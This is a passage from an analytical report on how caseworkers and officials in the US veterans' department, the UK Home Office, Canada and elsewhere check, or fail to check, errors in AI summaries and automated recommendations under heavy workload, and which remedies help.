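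The department's Office of Inspector General, an independent watchdog, examined an early version of these summaries in *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023). It reviewed 60 claims from veterans who said their high blood pressure had worsened, and found that the summaries for 28 of them had duplicate, incorrect or missing evidence. One summary listed a reading from 1902 for a veteran born in 1959 and presented several oxygen levels as blood pressure readings.

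A missing reading is harder to notice than one dated before the veteran was born, which an attentive rater would catch. In another case, a veteran had three readings on one day, only one of which was high enough for a larger payment. The sheet left out one of the two lower readings. The rater was supposed to go by the most common level, but apparently looked only at the two readings on the sheet and granted an increase that the full record did not support. This is one of the few documented cases in which an official seems to have accepted an omission in an automated summary.

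The sheet carried a warning that it did not cover all the sources a rater needed to check. Raters told the reviewers that they might use only the sheet despite the warning. They also said it was less helpful than they had expected, because they had to verify its contents.

Raters made the wrong decision in 16 of the 60 claims, but the inspector general mainly blamed guidance that differed from the department's own manual. The number of faulty sheets rose from 11 in the first 30 claims to 17 in the next 30, while wrong decisions stayed at eight. If raters had been copying the sheets' mistakes, wrong decisions would probably have risen too. But the samples are so small that both the rise in faulty sheets and the lack of a rise in wrong decisions could be due to chance.

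The department's quality reviewers did worse than the raters. They reported that the summary sheets were 100% accurate, including sheets in which the inspector general had found errors. A contractor later found problems in every sheet it examined. An official who led the project suggested that the internal reviewers lacked expertise in automation. Finding errors was these reviewers' main task, so competing work doesn't easily explain why they missed them.

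VA officials agreed with the findings and made several improvements, and the inspector general signed off on their progress in December 2025, according to The War Horse, a news organisation that covers the military. Jason Anderson, a rater who left in May 2025, told the outlet that the tool was "really hit or miss". It let him process more claims, but he often had to find what it had missed or fix its errors. His account suggests that some raters do check the tool's work, and that they spend part of the time it saves correcting it.

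This evidence does not link the errors to workload, because the inspector general did not compare raters who had more time with raters who had less. The tool may not require raters to decide faster. Paul Shute, who used to direct the department's benefits automation, told The War Horse that gathering and understanding the evidence and giving the veteran a decision took up about 86% of the time a claim was pending, and that the decision itself was among the quickest parts. If so, the department could cut waiting times substantially without giving raters less time to think.

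### Four minutes and forty-two seconds

The VA's most striking evidence on hurried checking concerns decisions made by people, not AI. The inspector general's report *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) examines an employee in Philadelphia who gave colleagues' decisions a final check before the department released them. In fiscal years 2022 through 2024, this employee approved about 85,300 claims, about 19 times the national average for the job, and spent an average of 4.7 minutes on each, compared with about 21 minutes for others in the same role.

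The reviewers examined 32 decisions that the employee had approved in the first half of 2024 and found at least one error in 27 (84%). They concluded that some errors probably got through because the employee had not opened the necessary documents. The 84% includes record-keeping mistakes that did not affect anyone's benefits. It should also be compared with the error rate among colleagues who took 21 minutes, since a longer check would also have missed some errors.

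The pace had causes beyond an unmanageable queue. The employee contributed over 35% of the Philadelphia office's target for completed claims each year, and that target was part of the office director's performance standards. One district director privately called the speed "definitely a red flag", but local managers defended it, saying the employee handled mostly simple claims. The limit they eventually set, eight to ten claims an hour, still left only six to eight minutes for each.

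The employee also met the department's quality standard in all three years. Quality reviewers looked at about three of the employee's cases a month, less than 1% of the work. VA leaders accepted both the inspector general's recommendations, which were to correct the errors and to reconsider how they control unusually fast approvals.

A final check of this kind is close to what a caseworker does with an AI draft, and the case shows that an agency can approve thousands of outputs a year with little idea of whether anyone has read them. But it involves one unusual employee, whom managers had given a special role, so we can't infer from it how ordinary staff respond when their caseload grows by a third.

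### Fewer staff and a rising accuracy rate

The department has since tried to process claims faster with fewer people. At a congressional hearing in July 2026, Representative Nikki Budzinski said it had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. She said that the department's automated tools often produced incorrect information and that some examiners felt like "unpaid software testers". She also said that the department punished employees for missing production targets without giving them reliable tools.

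Robert Orifici, a senior technology official at the department, replied that a trained employee decides every disability claim and that AI only supports the decision. Hogan (November 2026) reported in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* that employees were still complaining of mistakes by a tool that could delay or deny benefits.

Employees have also worked longer hours. In 2025 the department raised mandatory overtime from 20 to 25 hours a month, The War Horse reported. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals against the department's decisions, managers raised the quota for the most senior lawyers from three draft decisions a week to four. In a 40-hour week, that cuts the time for each draft from about 13 hours to 10. A lawyer who left the board said exhausted colleagues would miss evidence. The department said the higher quota reflected the abilities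 of its most experienced lawyers.

The department's accuracy rose while it was processing claims faster, which suggests that this pressure was not making staff accept many more errors. Accuracy on individual medical issues fell from about 97% in spring 2022 to 90% by the end of the Biden administration, then recovered to about 94%, still short of the 98% target. MeriTalk reported that the average time to process a claim fell from 141.5 days to 80.7 during the recovery.

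Staff experience may explain much of this pattern. The department hired more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, and some observers told The War Horse that the earlier fall happened because the new employees needed training. By 2026, those who stayed would have known the work better. The tools may also have improved.

The figures may also miss errors. In *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026), Lisa Van Haeren, who directs evaluations and audits for the inspector general, says the benefits administration's focus on production lowers quality. She says the department uses a limited checklist to look for errors, and that her office finds a higher error rate. The department says it uses a statistically significant random sample.

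A limited checklist could still show whether accuracy is rising or falling if it misses about the same share of errors each year. It would mislead if the kind of error changed. For example, if raters relied more on summaries that left out evidence, and quality reviewers used the same summaries, decisions could get worse while measured accuracy improved.

Appeals don't answer the question either. Katz reports that the federal court for veterans' claims found errors in 9,600 of the more than 10,000 appeals it received in the 2025 fiscal year. But veterans had already lost these cases inside the department and thought them worth taking to court, so they are weak evidence about ordinary claims. A senior official told Congress that veterans appeal about 11% of decisions, and that this rate has held steady as the number of decisions has grown.

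Thomas warned Congress that generative AI can make errors harder to detect because even its designers may not fully understand how it produces an output. This lack of understanding matters less for a summary than for a prediction, since a rater can check a summary against the medical records without knowing how the system wrote it. The larger obstacle to checking a summary is the time it takes to read the records.

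The department may be able to test the effect of workload. Mandatory overtime began in May 2025, stopped in October during a government shutdown, and resumed in December. If the department's systems log which documents each rater opens, analysts could compare how often the same rater looked beyond the summary sheet in months with and without overtime. They could also audit a sample of claims with faulty sheets from each period. The shutdown would complicate the comparison, but it would still provide better evidence about workload than any of the figures now public. The existing record shows staff under pressure, tools that make mistakes, and some decisions that seem to repeat those mistakes.

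### Survivors' claims with no reviewer

Orifici's assurance covered disability claims. For some payments to the families of dead veterans, the department uses a system that can read the documents, grant the claim and send the letter without human involvement. If it can't grant a claim, it passes the file to staff.

In *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), the inspector general estimated that the system had granted about 8,100 claims in a year. Nearly all of the decisions or letters had at least one legal or procedural defect, such as an incomplete summary of the evidence. The evidence supported payment in most cases, but at least 2% of the decisions led to improper payments, totalling at least $2.7 million. In some of those decisions, the system had granted benefits without medical evidence that connected the death to military service.

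As in Robodebt, these errors passed because there was no reviewer, so they aren't evidence about hurried staff. The department's later quality checks were also weaker for automated claims than for claims staff had handled. Its checklist for automated claims mostly covered whether the system had extracted the wrong data, broken its own rules or decided a claim wrongly because of a defect. It did not focus on the legal and procedural requirements that nearly all the decisions or letters had failed to meet in some way.

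VA officials accepted one of the three recommendations in full and the other two with reservations. They objected to the sampling method and to any suggestion that automated and manual claims needed identical checklists. The inspector general replied that it wanted equal scrutiny, not identical checklists, and that the department's own quality staff had agreed with its error findings.

### Job cuts in New Zealand

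New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development has cut jobs while expanding automated decisions. The Public Service Association, its staff's union, argued in *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (August 2026) that this combination would produce more mistakes. The union pointed to benefit payments the ministry had wrongly suspended and to thousands of pensioners who had missed a winter energy payment.

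But the union attributes the wrongful suspensions to a rushed law change that it says was "processed by real people". Staff had to apply complicated new rules after the ministry had lost hundreds of employees. This is evidence, from an interested party, that an overloaded office makes mistakes. No AI output was involved, so the case can't show that overloaded staff accept a machine's errors. The union's warning about automation is a prediction, and a reasonable one if the ministry cuts the staff who would monitor the system.

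According to the union, the minister responsible, Louise Upston, said she expects the ministry to manage its "operational workloads". Her reply did not specify how many staff the ministry would need to check automated decisions properly.

### Choosing claims in Britain and drafting rulings in Nevada

In November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was live-testing a model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims staff should review. Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The department has said of its AI tools in general that they do not replace human judgment.

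A model that selects claims for review can cause over-reliance in a less obvious way than one that recommends decisions. A reviewer who knows the model selected a claim may assume something is wrong with it, and a busy reviewer may suspend a payment before looking for an innocent explanation. A fraudulent or mistaken claim that the model does not select may never reach a reviewer, however much time the office has.

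The department could measure the first problem by mixing randomly chosen claims with those the model selected, and telling only one of two groups of reviewers which were which. If the group that knew wrongly found fault with more of the model's selections than the other group did, the labels would be influencing them. Repeating the comparison in busy and quiet weeks would show whether workload made the influence stronger. A live test is a good time to do this, because the department has to check the model's results anyway.

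Nevada's employment department announced in 2024 that it would use a Google AI system to draft rulings on unemployment appeals, based on transcripts of the hearings. Officials said a person would review every ruling before it went out. They reportedly hoped to cut the time spent on each ruling from several hours to about five minutes.

An hour of speech is about 9,000 words, which take about 36 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Someone with five minutes for a ruling could read the draft and perhaps look up a passage or two, but could not compare it with the whole transcript. Whether that is enough depends on who reviews the draft. An official who conducted the hearing might remember that the claimant had produced a doctor's note and notice that the draft left it out. If the state saved time by giving the draft to a colleague who had not been there, the colleague would have little to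 check it against. The caseworkers who followed a chatbot's wrong answers about food benefits were in a similar position, since they could check the answers only against their memory of the rules.

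## Visa, asylum and border decisions

Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, gives asylum caseworkers AI summaries of interviews whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. A caseworker who checks a summary properly has to read the transcript, so the summary saves little time. Enforcement officials, visa officers and passport officers face similar problems, though there is less public evidence about how they handle them.

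### Two tools for asylum caseworkers

The Home Office uses two AI tools in asylum casework. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarises government notes on conditions in applicants' home countries. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of an applicant's interview. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that the search tool was in full use by July 2025 and the summary tool by April 2026, and that both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Alsherif works for Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that wants the Home Office to suspend both tools.

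The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots that ran from May to December 2024. Caseworkers logged the time they spent on each case, with or without a tool, and some later answered a survey.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
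| Survey responses | 26 | 39 |
| Would keep using the tool | 65% | 54% |
| Doubts about accuracy | 23% not fully confident | 5% not confident |

The summaries cut the time caseworkers spent reviewing a transcript by 32%, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. In the survey, which had 26 responses, 77% said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% said they contained the right amount of information. About six people (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries.

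The pilot couldn't show whether caseworkers would catch a bad summary, because specialists checked every summary first and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. Specialists now check only a small sample.

The Home Office found no effect on the quality of decisions, as reviewers upheld a similar share of those made with and without the summaries. It did not publish how many decisions they reviewed. Even if they reviewed all 429 cases in the summary pilot, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way (assuming roughly half of decisions met the standard), so they could have missed a substantial decline in quality.

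The Home Office interviewed users to look for over-reliance. None of the 11 it asked about the summaries thought they had influenced their decisions. But users can't report omissions they didn't notice.

### What counts as a failed summary

Between April and July 2026, after the rollout, Home Office specialists checked 203 AI summaries of asylum interviews. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. It is unclear what happened to the other 19. The results became public through freedom of information requests, which Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* drew on in October.

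According to the Home Office reply that Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency, which concerns factual accuracy. They also score relevance, including whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score alone doesn't make it fail. A specialist might still consider a summary not useful because of what it left out, so some of the 45 failures may be due to omissions. But a summary that was accurate and otherwise helpful could pass even if it left out a fact on which the claim depended.

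Specialists sent 56 summaries to a second review, including those that had failed, and 30 failed again. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that the campaigners give two failure rates, 22% after the first review and 15% after the second, and consider both significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. The comparison is rough because the pilot's reviewers removed summaries for missing information, which the later test doesn't treat as a failure in itself. The later test can also fail an accurate summary for being unhelpful.

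Open Rights Group also objects that the specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries. That figure assumes the tool produced about 70,000 summaries in four months, an estimate based on the number of cases the Home Office handles. The true number is not public. But if the specialists chose their 203 summaries at random, the sample is large enough to put the first-review failure rate between about 16% and 28%, however many summaries the tool produced. It is too small to show whether the tool does worse with particular nationalities or kinds of claim.

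According to Illingworth, the inbox where caseworkers can report bad summaries received seven reports in four months. If the tool had produced only 5,000 summaries in that time and 15% were faulty, caseworkers would have received about 750 faulty summaries and reported fewer than one in a hundred. They may have noticed many more and worked around them, since reporting a summary takes time and doesn't help with the current case. Either way, the small number of reports is not evidence that the summaries are good.

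The search tool gets less scrutiny. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the minister responsible confirmed in August 2026 that the Home Office had stopped testing it. Its design offers some protection, because caseworkers are supposed to open the full policy note as well.

### Why omissions are hard to catch

An applicant might mention on page 34 of the transcript that police held her for two days in 2019. If the summary wrongly gives two weeks, a caseworker can search the transcript for "police" and correct the mistake in a minute. But if the summary omits the detention, nothing prompts a search, and the caseworker can find it only by reading the transcript, which took more than an hour in the pilot's comparison group.

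Time pressure could therefore be more dangerous with summaries than with many other AI outputs. A hurried caseworker can still check a few statements that look odd, but no quick check covers everything a summary might have left out. A full check is the work that the Home Office bought the tool to reduce.

The pilot summaries did not include references showing where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left them out to keep the tool simple, and some users said they saved little time as a result. Adding references would make wrong statements much quicker to check but would do little to reveal omissions, since a missing fact has no reference. They could even make omissions harder to catch if caseworkers got used to opening only the pages the summary cited.

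Ministers say that caseworkers still read every document. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved came from reviewing transcripts, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This objection is strong but not conclusive, because people read a story faster when they know its outline. Pilot users also described the summary as a refresher, and a caseworker who reads a transcript closely and later skims it with a summary takes a smaller risk than one who never read it.

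Alsherif and Deen point out that caseworkers don't have to check the AI output against its source. A duty to read all the evidence is not quite the same as a duty to compare it with the AI output. The medical students who opened the right drug reference and still missed the danger had, in effect, read the evidence without making that comparison.

The best protection against over-reliance on AI may be for the caseworker who decides a claim to have conducted the interview. In a 2025 survey of caseworkers by the borders inspectorate, 73% said their unit always or often had the same person do both. That person might remember a detail from the interview, such as a detention, that a colleague taking over the file would not know from memory. Even the interviewer's memory will fade, though, and Open Rights Group calculated that the average time between interview and decision was 29% longer after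 April 2026 than in the same period of 2025.

### Targets and turnover

The survey is part of an inspection that ran from June to December 2025. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, found that the Home Office had reduced its backlog in ways that harmed the quality of decisions and staff morale.

Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 caseworkers left, an annual rate of 42%, typically after about 11 months in the job. The Home Office replied that the rate had been higher in 2021. Because of this turnover, many caseworkers are new, and many files pass to someone who never met the applicant. The Home Office expected the search tool to help new staff in particular, but they are also the least likely to know when its answer is wrong.

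In July 2025 the Home Office raised its productivity targets, although none of its main decision units was meeting its quality target. Every unit had the search tool by then. Tuckett does not connect the two changes, and a time-and-motion study later supported the new targets. But higher targets could use up some or all of the 37 minutes the tool saves per case, as in the hypothetical office described earlier.

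Of the 252 caseworkers who answered the survey question about targets, 86% disagreed that the targets were at the right level. 84% thought that senior managers prioritised quantity, while 2% thought they prioritised quality. Senior managers told inspectors that quantity and quality mattered equally and that the targets were achievable, and they blamed staff difficulties on a lack of skills. Both sides could be partly right, since the Home Office had quickly recruited more than 800 caseworkers in 2023 without testing them for the skills the job required.

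The inspection contains better evidence about time pressure in interviews than in decisions. The Home Office limited interviews to two hours in 2023 and later allowed extensions. Tuckett found files in which caseworkers had asked applicants to keep their answers short or had not explored important facts. An internal review in autumn 2024 had found the same problems, and the stated reason was time pressure. About 2% of interviews led to a further interview before the limit, compared with nearly 18% between October 2024 and June 2025. Less experienced interviewers probably account for part of the increase.

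These interviews limit what anyone can learn from checking a summary. If the caseworker cut the applicant off before she mentioned the detention, it isn't in the transcript either. The caseworker could read every page and find the summary accurate without learning about the detention.

Measured quality improved slightly as the backlog shrank, much as it did in the US veterans' department. Home Office reviewers rated 45% of sampled decisions satisfactory in the year to March 2024 and 54% in the year to October 2025, still far below the 75% target. The backlog fell from 97,787 cases to about 58,500 over roughly the same period. The reviewers thought most of the unsatisfactory decisions still had the right outcome, and they considered only 6% of all sampled decisions probably wrong.

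It is unclear how reliable these scores are. The Home Office calculated 62% where the inspectors calculated 54%, and they could not reconcile the figures. In 2025, a Home Office team separately examined 47 asylum grants and found that 37 lacked enough evidence to support a decision. The sample was small and covered only grants, but the result differs greatly from the routine scores. The evaluation of the AI pilots relied on the same scoring system to conclude that the tools had not affected quality.

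The inspection came too early to show the effect of the summaries. Only 6 of the caseworkers surveyed had used the summary tool, while 95 had used the search tool and 38 had used other AI tools. Of those who gave an opinion, 40% agreed that AI tools had made them more productive and 28% disagreed. Inspectors also found that some staff had improperly used the general-purpose AI assistants Copilot and ChatGPT in interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with this misuse. Staff under pressure may turn to whatever tool is available, but the inspectors did not report whether misuse was more common in busier units.

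The tools have not visibly sped up the system either. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, Open Rights Group calculated that average monthly initial asylum decisions were about 42% lower after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025. The tools may still have saved time, because a smaller backlog leaves fewer cases to decide and the loss of experienced staff could outweigh the minutes saved on each case.

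### Recommending people for enforcement

The Home Office also uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which people immigration officials should consider for action. It applies written rules to the department's records and returns a prioritised list. An official then accepts or rejects each recommendation.

The Home Office described the tool to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's information rights regulator, during a dispute over which documents it had to release. According to the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), the department said the tool doesn't recommend whether to grant or refuse an application. The department also said it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting the tool's recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. The ICO accepted this description and let the department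 withhold the remaining information, but it was ruling on disclosure and did not investigate how often officials accept bad recommendations.

Privacy International, a campaign group that spent a year requesting the documents, read them differently. *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that officials facing demanding targets and large backlogs will find it easier to rubber-stamp the tool's suggestions.

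The duty to explain a rejection probably adds the most work in unclear cases. An official who sees that the person has already left the country can write that in a few seconds. An official who merely suspects that the record is incomplete has to investigate before writing anything. When other cases are waiting, it is easier to drop the suspicion and accept. The rule could therefore let many subtle errors through while officials still catch most of the obvious ones, and a manager who read only the explanations would think the rule harmless.

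The time limits add to the problem. An official who accepts 30 recommendations in a hurry may be unable to change them in the tool the next week, but could still correct a hasty rejection.

Accepting a recommendation also takes work, however. The Home Office told the regulator that staff must enter an accepted recommendation in the main casework systems before it leads to action. If that takes ten minutes and explaining a rejection takes two, an official trying to get through the list might save time by rejecting. Officials could still have more reason to accept if managers count enforcement actions but not rejections. No one has published how long either task takes, so the risk Privacy International describes is plausible but unmeasured.

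Privacy International also notes that Home Office records have listed thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. An official who checks a recommendation against one of these records will find that the two match, even though the record is wrong.

Computer Weekly reported that the group later filed a complaint arguing that the tool's "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept its recommendations with little scrutiny. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) still lists the tool among those the Home Office was trialling or using in October 2026.

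The Home Office may already have some of the data it needs to test the claim. It told the regulator that staff check a random sample of data from the tool's rules every year. If the sample reveals wrong recommendations, the department could check how many officials accepted, and whether they accepted more in the weeks when their lists were longest.

### Visa triage in Canada

Canada's immigration department began using a statistical model in 2018 to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India, and later extended it to other countries. The model identifies straightforward applications and can approve their eligibility without an officer, although an officer still checks for reasons to bar the applicant. Officers decide all other applications. The department says the model never refuses an application or recommends refusal.

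The department also uses Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that displays information from many applications in a spreadsheet and helps officers write refusal notes. The department says Chinook contains no AI and makes no decisions. But the spreadsheet, like an asylum summary, may leave out relevant details. For example, it can show an applicant's bank balance but may not have room for a letter explaining where the money came from. An officer working quickly through the rows has to open the application to find that letter.

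In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant argued that Chinook had decided his case. The Federal Court found that a visa officer had made the decision, although it accepted that AI had helped to assemble the input. It held that the test was reasonableness, whether or not the officer had used AI.

This approach gives applicants some protection against omissions. They know what they submitted, so they can tell a court that the officer ignored the letter. But the court looks at the officer's reasons and the record, which may not show how long the officer spent on the file or whether the officer opened the letter. An unchecked decision with sensible reasons would probably stand. Nobody is likely to challenge a visa that an officer granted by mistake.

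### Seconds at passport control

Border officers have far less time than caseworkers, with reported targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. Passport officers are also not especially good at comparing faces, even without AI. In a 2014 test by the psychologist David White and colleagues, Australian passport officers accepted about 14% of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them and rejected about 6% of genuine ones. Officers with more years in the job did no better. These officers issued passports and did not work at the border, but the task of comparing faces is much the same.

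An officer who is less accurate than a facial recognition system can still catch many of the impostors it misses. Suppose the system misses 5% of impostors (an invented figure) and the officer misses 14%. If their mistakes are unrelated and either can stop a traveller, only 0.7% of impostors get past both. If the officer always agrees with the system, 5% get through. In practice the officer's check would help less than this, because an impostor who closely resembles the photograph is likely to fool both.

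Checking the system's match also takes time. An officer who spends 55 seconds on each traveller sees about 65 an hour and, with a 6% error rate, would wrongly doubt about four of them. If each doubt takes five minutes to resolve, the officer spends about 20 minutes of every hour resolving doubts about honest travellers. Impostors are so rare that the officer may never see the benefit of this work, but can always see the queue. The officer therefore has good reason to accept the system's match, even though the second check is worthwhile only if the officer is willing to disagree with the system.

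### Where the saved minutes go

The Home Office says its officials remain responsible. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), a spokesperson said trained caseworkers make asylum decisions and use the AI tools only to help navigate interview records and policy information. Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) records a minister's answer that caseworkers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim. The department also says IPIC saves staff from searching for the next case, leaving more time for casework.

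The claim that tools save time for judgment is more convincing for some tools than for others. Finding the next file or the right policy note requires little judgment about a person. But caseworkers form a view of an applicant's credibility while reading an interview, so a tool that shortens the reading may also remove some of that judgment.

Formal responsibility also doesn't show how much an official checked. A caseworker who reads only the summary makes the decision, in the Home Office's sense, just as much as one who studies the transcript for an hour. Records of how long caseworkers keep each transcript open would help distinguish the two, especially if the department compared busy weeks with quiet ones, and inherited cases with those in which the caseworker had interviewed the applicant.

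The summaries that failed the specialists' checks offer a more direct test. A reviewer could read each decision to see whether the caseworker repeated the summary's error or left the same fact out of the reasoning. Provided the specialists had not warned the caseworkers, those 45 cases could give a first estimate of how often caseworkers accept faulty summaries, but they are too few to show whether workload affects that rate. By the calculation used earlier for the laboratory experiments, detecting a rise in accepted errors from 40% to 50% would take about 384 faulty summaries from busy periods and as many from quiet ones. At a failure rate of 22%, specialists would have to check about 3,500 summaries to find that many, which would take nearly six years at their recent pace.

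A controlled test on old files with planted errors, like the one suggested earlier for a benefits agency, would be quicker. Bot Mutiny reports that the Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations of the tools and that the inspectorate is considering its topics for next year. If the new evaluations, like the pilot, remove faulty summaries before caseworkers see them, they too will not show whether caseworkers over-rely on the tools.

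## What helps people catch AI errors under heavy workload

A caseworker who has three minutes per case can't use a remedy that takes five. Evaluating any proposal to reduce over-reliance therefore requires answering three questions: whether people accept fewer wrong outputs, how many minutes it takes, and whether it works when people are busy. Researchers have answered the first question for a few changes to what caseworkers see on the screen, but they have seldom tested these changes on busy people. The argument for caseload limits, audits and other management remedies is based mostly on arithmetic and on studies of work without AI.

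### Prompts that make people think first

A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three of them with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

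| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with a forcing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The prompts reduced over-reliance, but they restored less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

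The prompts also did not make people more accurate overall. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, about 67% of people with a prompt picked the right ingredient, compared with 72% of those without one. Per 100 questions, people with a prompt therefore gave about five more correct answers where the AI was wrong and about four fewer where it was right. That trade makes sense for an agency only where accepting a wrong output does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

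A 30-second wait on each of 20 cases adds up to 10 minutes a day. In the hypothetical office described earlier, that is a sixth of the time available for checking, and a busy caseworker might spend the wait on another file. A button takes one click. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three prompts, so their study gives no reason to choose the slowest. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can add to cognitive load and make performance worse.

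Deciding before seeing the AI's answer is the approach with the best evidence under time pressure. In the logic-puzzle experiment, hurried people who answered first over-relied on the AI less, but they took about a third longer on each puzzle.

Asking caseworkers to record their own judgment before they see the AI's output suits a risk score or a recommendation, because they have to read the file anyway. With a summary, they would have to read the original first, perhaps a 50-page transcript, and the summary would no longer save them that work. An agency could ask for an initial judgment after a quick skim, but hurried staff might type anything to get to the next screen.

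### Explanations and links to the evidence

Explanations are the easiest remedy for AI suppliers to add, but their record is poor. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often do too little to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. In one of the studies, complex explanations added to people's mental load. In another, very simple ones made people the most vulnerable to wrong advice. In a third, offering several kinds of explanation did not help people spot the AI's errors.

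The review excludes conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on explanations, and only three of its studies concern public administration. Its conclusion still fits the maze experiments, in which an explanation helped only when it made checking much quicker than doing the task.

Checking is quicker when each claim in an AI output links to the passage it came from. Suppose a summary makes 20 claims about an interview. If a caseworker needs 90 seconds to find each passage in the transcript, checking them all takes half an hour. If links cut this to 20 seconds per claim, checking takes about seven minutes, which a busy caseworker might occasionally have.

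However, links don't reveal omissions, and they may draw attention away from them. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which radiologists saw heatmaps, coloured overlays that mark the areas behind an AI's judgment. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they encouraged over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists focused on the marked areas and neglected the rest of the image.

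To help caseworkers catch omissions, the tool could show them the pages that no statement cites. If the 20 statements draw on 15 pages of a 50-page transcript, the caseworker could skim the other 35 for anything important. That would still take far longer than seven minutes, so an agency that needs to catch omissions has to give caseworkers time to read, however the tool displays the transcript.

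### Warnings and training

A warning takes almost no time, which makes it attractive to a busy agency. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of warning on 93 people, mostly students, who used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten job applicants. The dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. Participants had up to ten minutes for each of two vacancies. One group received only basic instructions. Another was also told that similar systems make errors and that checking was essential. A third was told that data protection law made them responsible for verifying the assessment and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

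People who had read about errors opened more of the detailed pages, an average of 15 compared with 8 in the basic group for the first vacancy. The published averages suggest that they spent no more time on the applicants' pages in total, so they probably spent less time on each page. They did not choose significantly better applicants. For the first vacancy they picked an average of 4.4 of the five best, compared with 4.1 in the basic group, and for the second they picked 4.4 compared with 4.5. They still rated their own decisions more highly. The reminder about legal responsibility had no significant effect on checking or choices.

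The high scores left little room for improvement, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. People who checked more tended to choose better applicants, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The experiment does show that a warning can increase visible checking and confidence without a clear gain in accuracy, so an agency that judged the warning by counting opened pages would think it had worked.

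Training seems to help more when it teaches the subject than when it teaches about AI. Romeo and Conti report that non-experts relied less on wrong predictions after researchers gave them relevant knowledge, and that health workers with wound-care training were less likely to agree with wrong advice about wounds. In a study of AI knowledge, people with a moderate amount over-relied more than those with very little or a lot. A short course on AI could therefore leave staff overconfident, while the same hours spent on benefit rules might help them notice a wrong answer. None of these results shows whether the knowledge still helps when people are short of time.

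### Making time to check

A cap on caseload deals with the shortage of time directly. With T minutes in the day and f minutes of other work on each case, the number of cases that leaves m minutes for each check is

T ÷ (f + m).

In the hypothetical office, each caseworker has 420 minutes a day (T) and spends 18 minutes per case on work other than checking (f), so a ten-minute check limits them to 15 cases a day. If an AI tool cuts the other work to 8 minutes, the limit rises to 23. An agency can reserve enough time for a proper check first and then allocate the rest of the time the tool saves, whereas setting a production target first may leave no time for checking.

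A cap makes people in the queue wait longer. The office's 50 caseworkers would finish 750 cases a day while 600 arrive, so the backlog of 24,000 would take 160 working days to clear instead of the 60 the minister promised. To keep the promise with ten-minute checks, the office would need 67 caseworkers. A family without money for food might reasonably prefer a quick decision with a higher risk of error, particularly if the error would be in their favour.

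The patent study suggests that more time would change decisions, but caseworkers might spend it on whatever work their manager counts. Setting aside review time in which new cases and phone calls don't count would make that harder. The 1993 flight simulation supports the idea, but the prescribing experiment suggests that some people would still miss errors in evidence they had opened.

### Where to spend 100 minutes

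Suppose a caseworker has 100 minutes to check 50 AI outputs, five of which are wrong. They could spend two minutes on each, or spend ten minutes on each of the ten riskiest and accept the other 40 unchecked. In the checking-time model used earlier, a two-minute check catches 45% of errors and a ten-minute check catches 95%.

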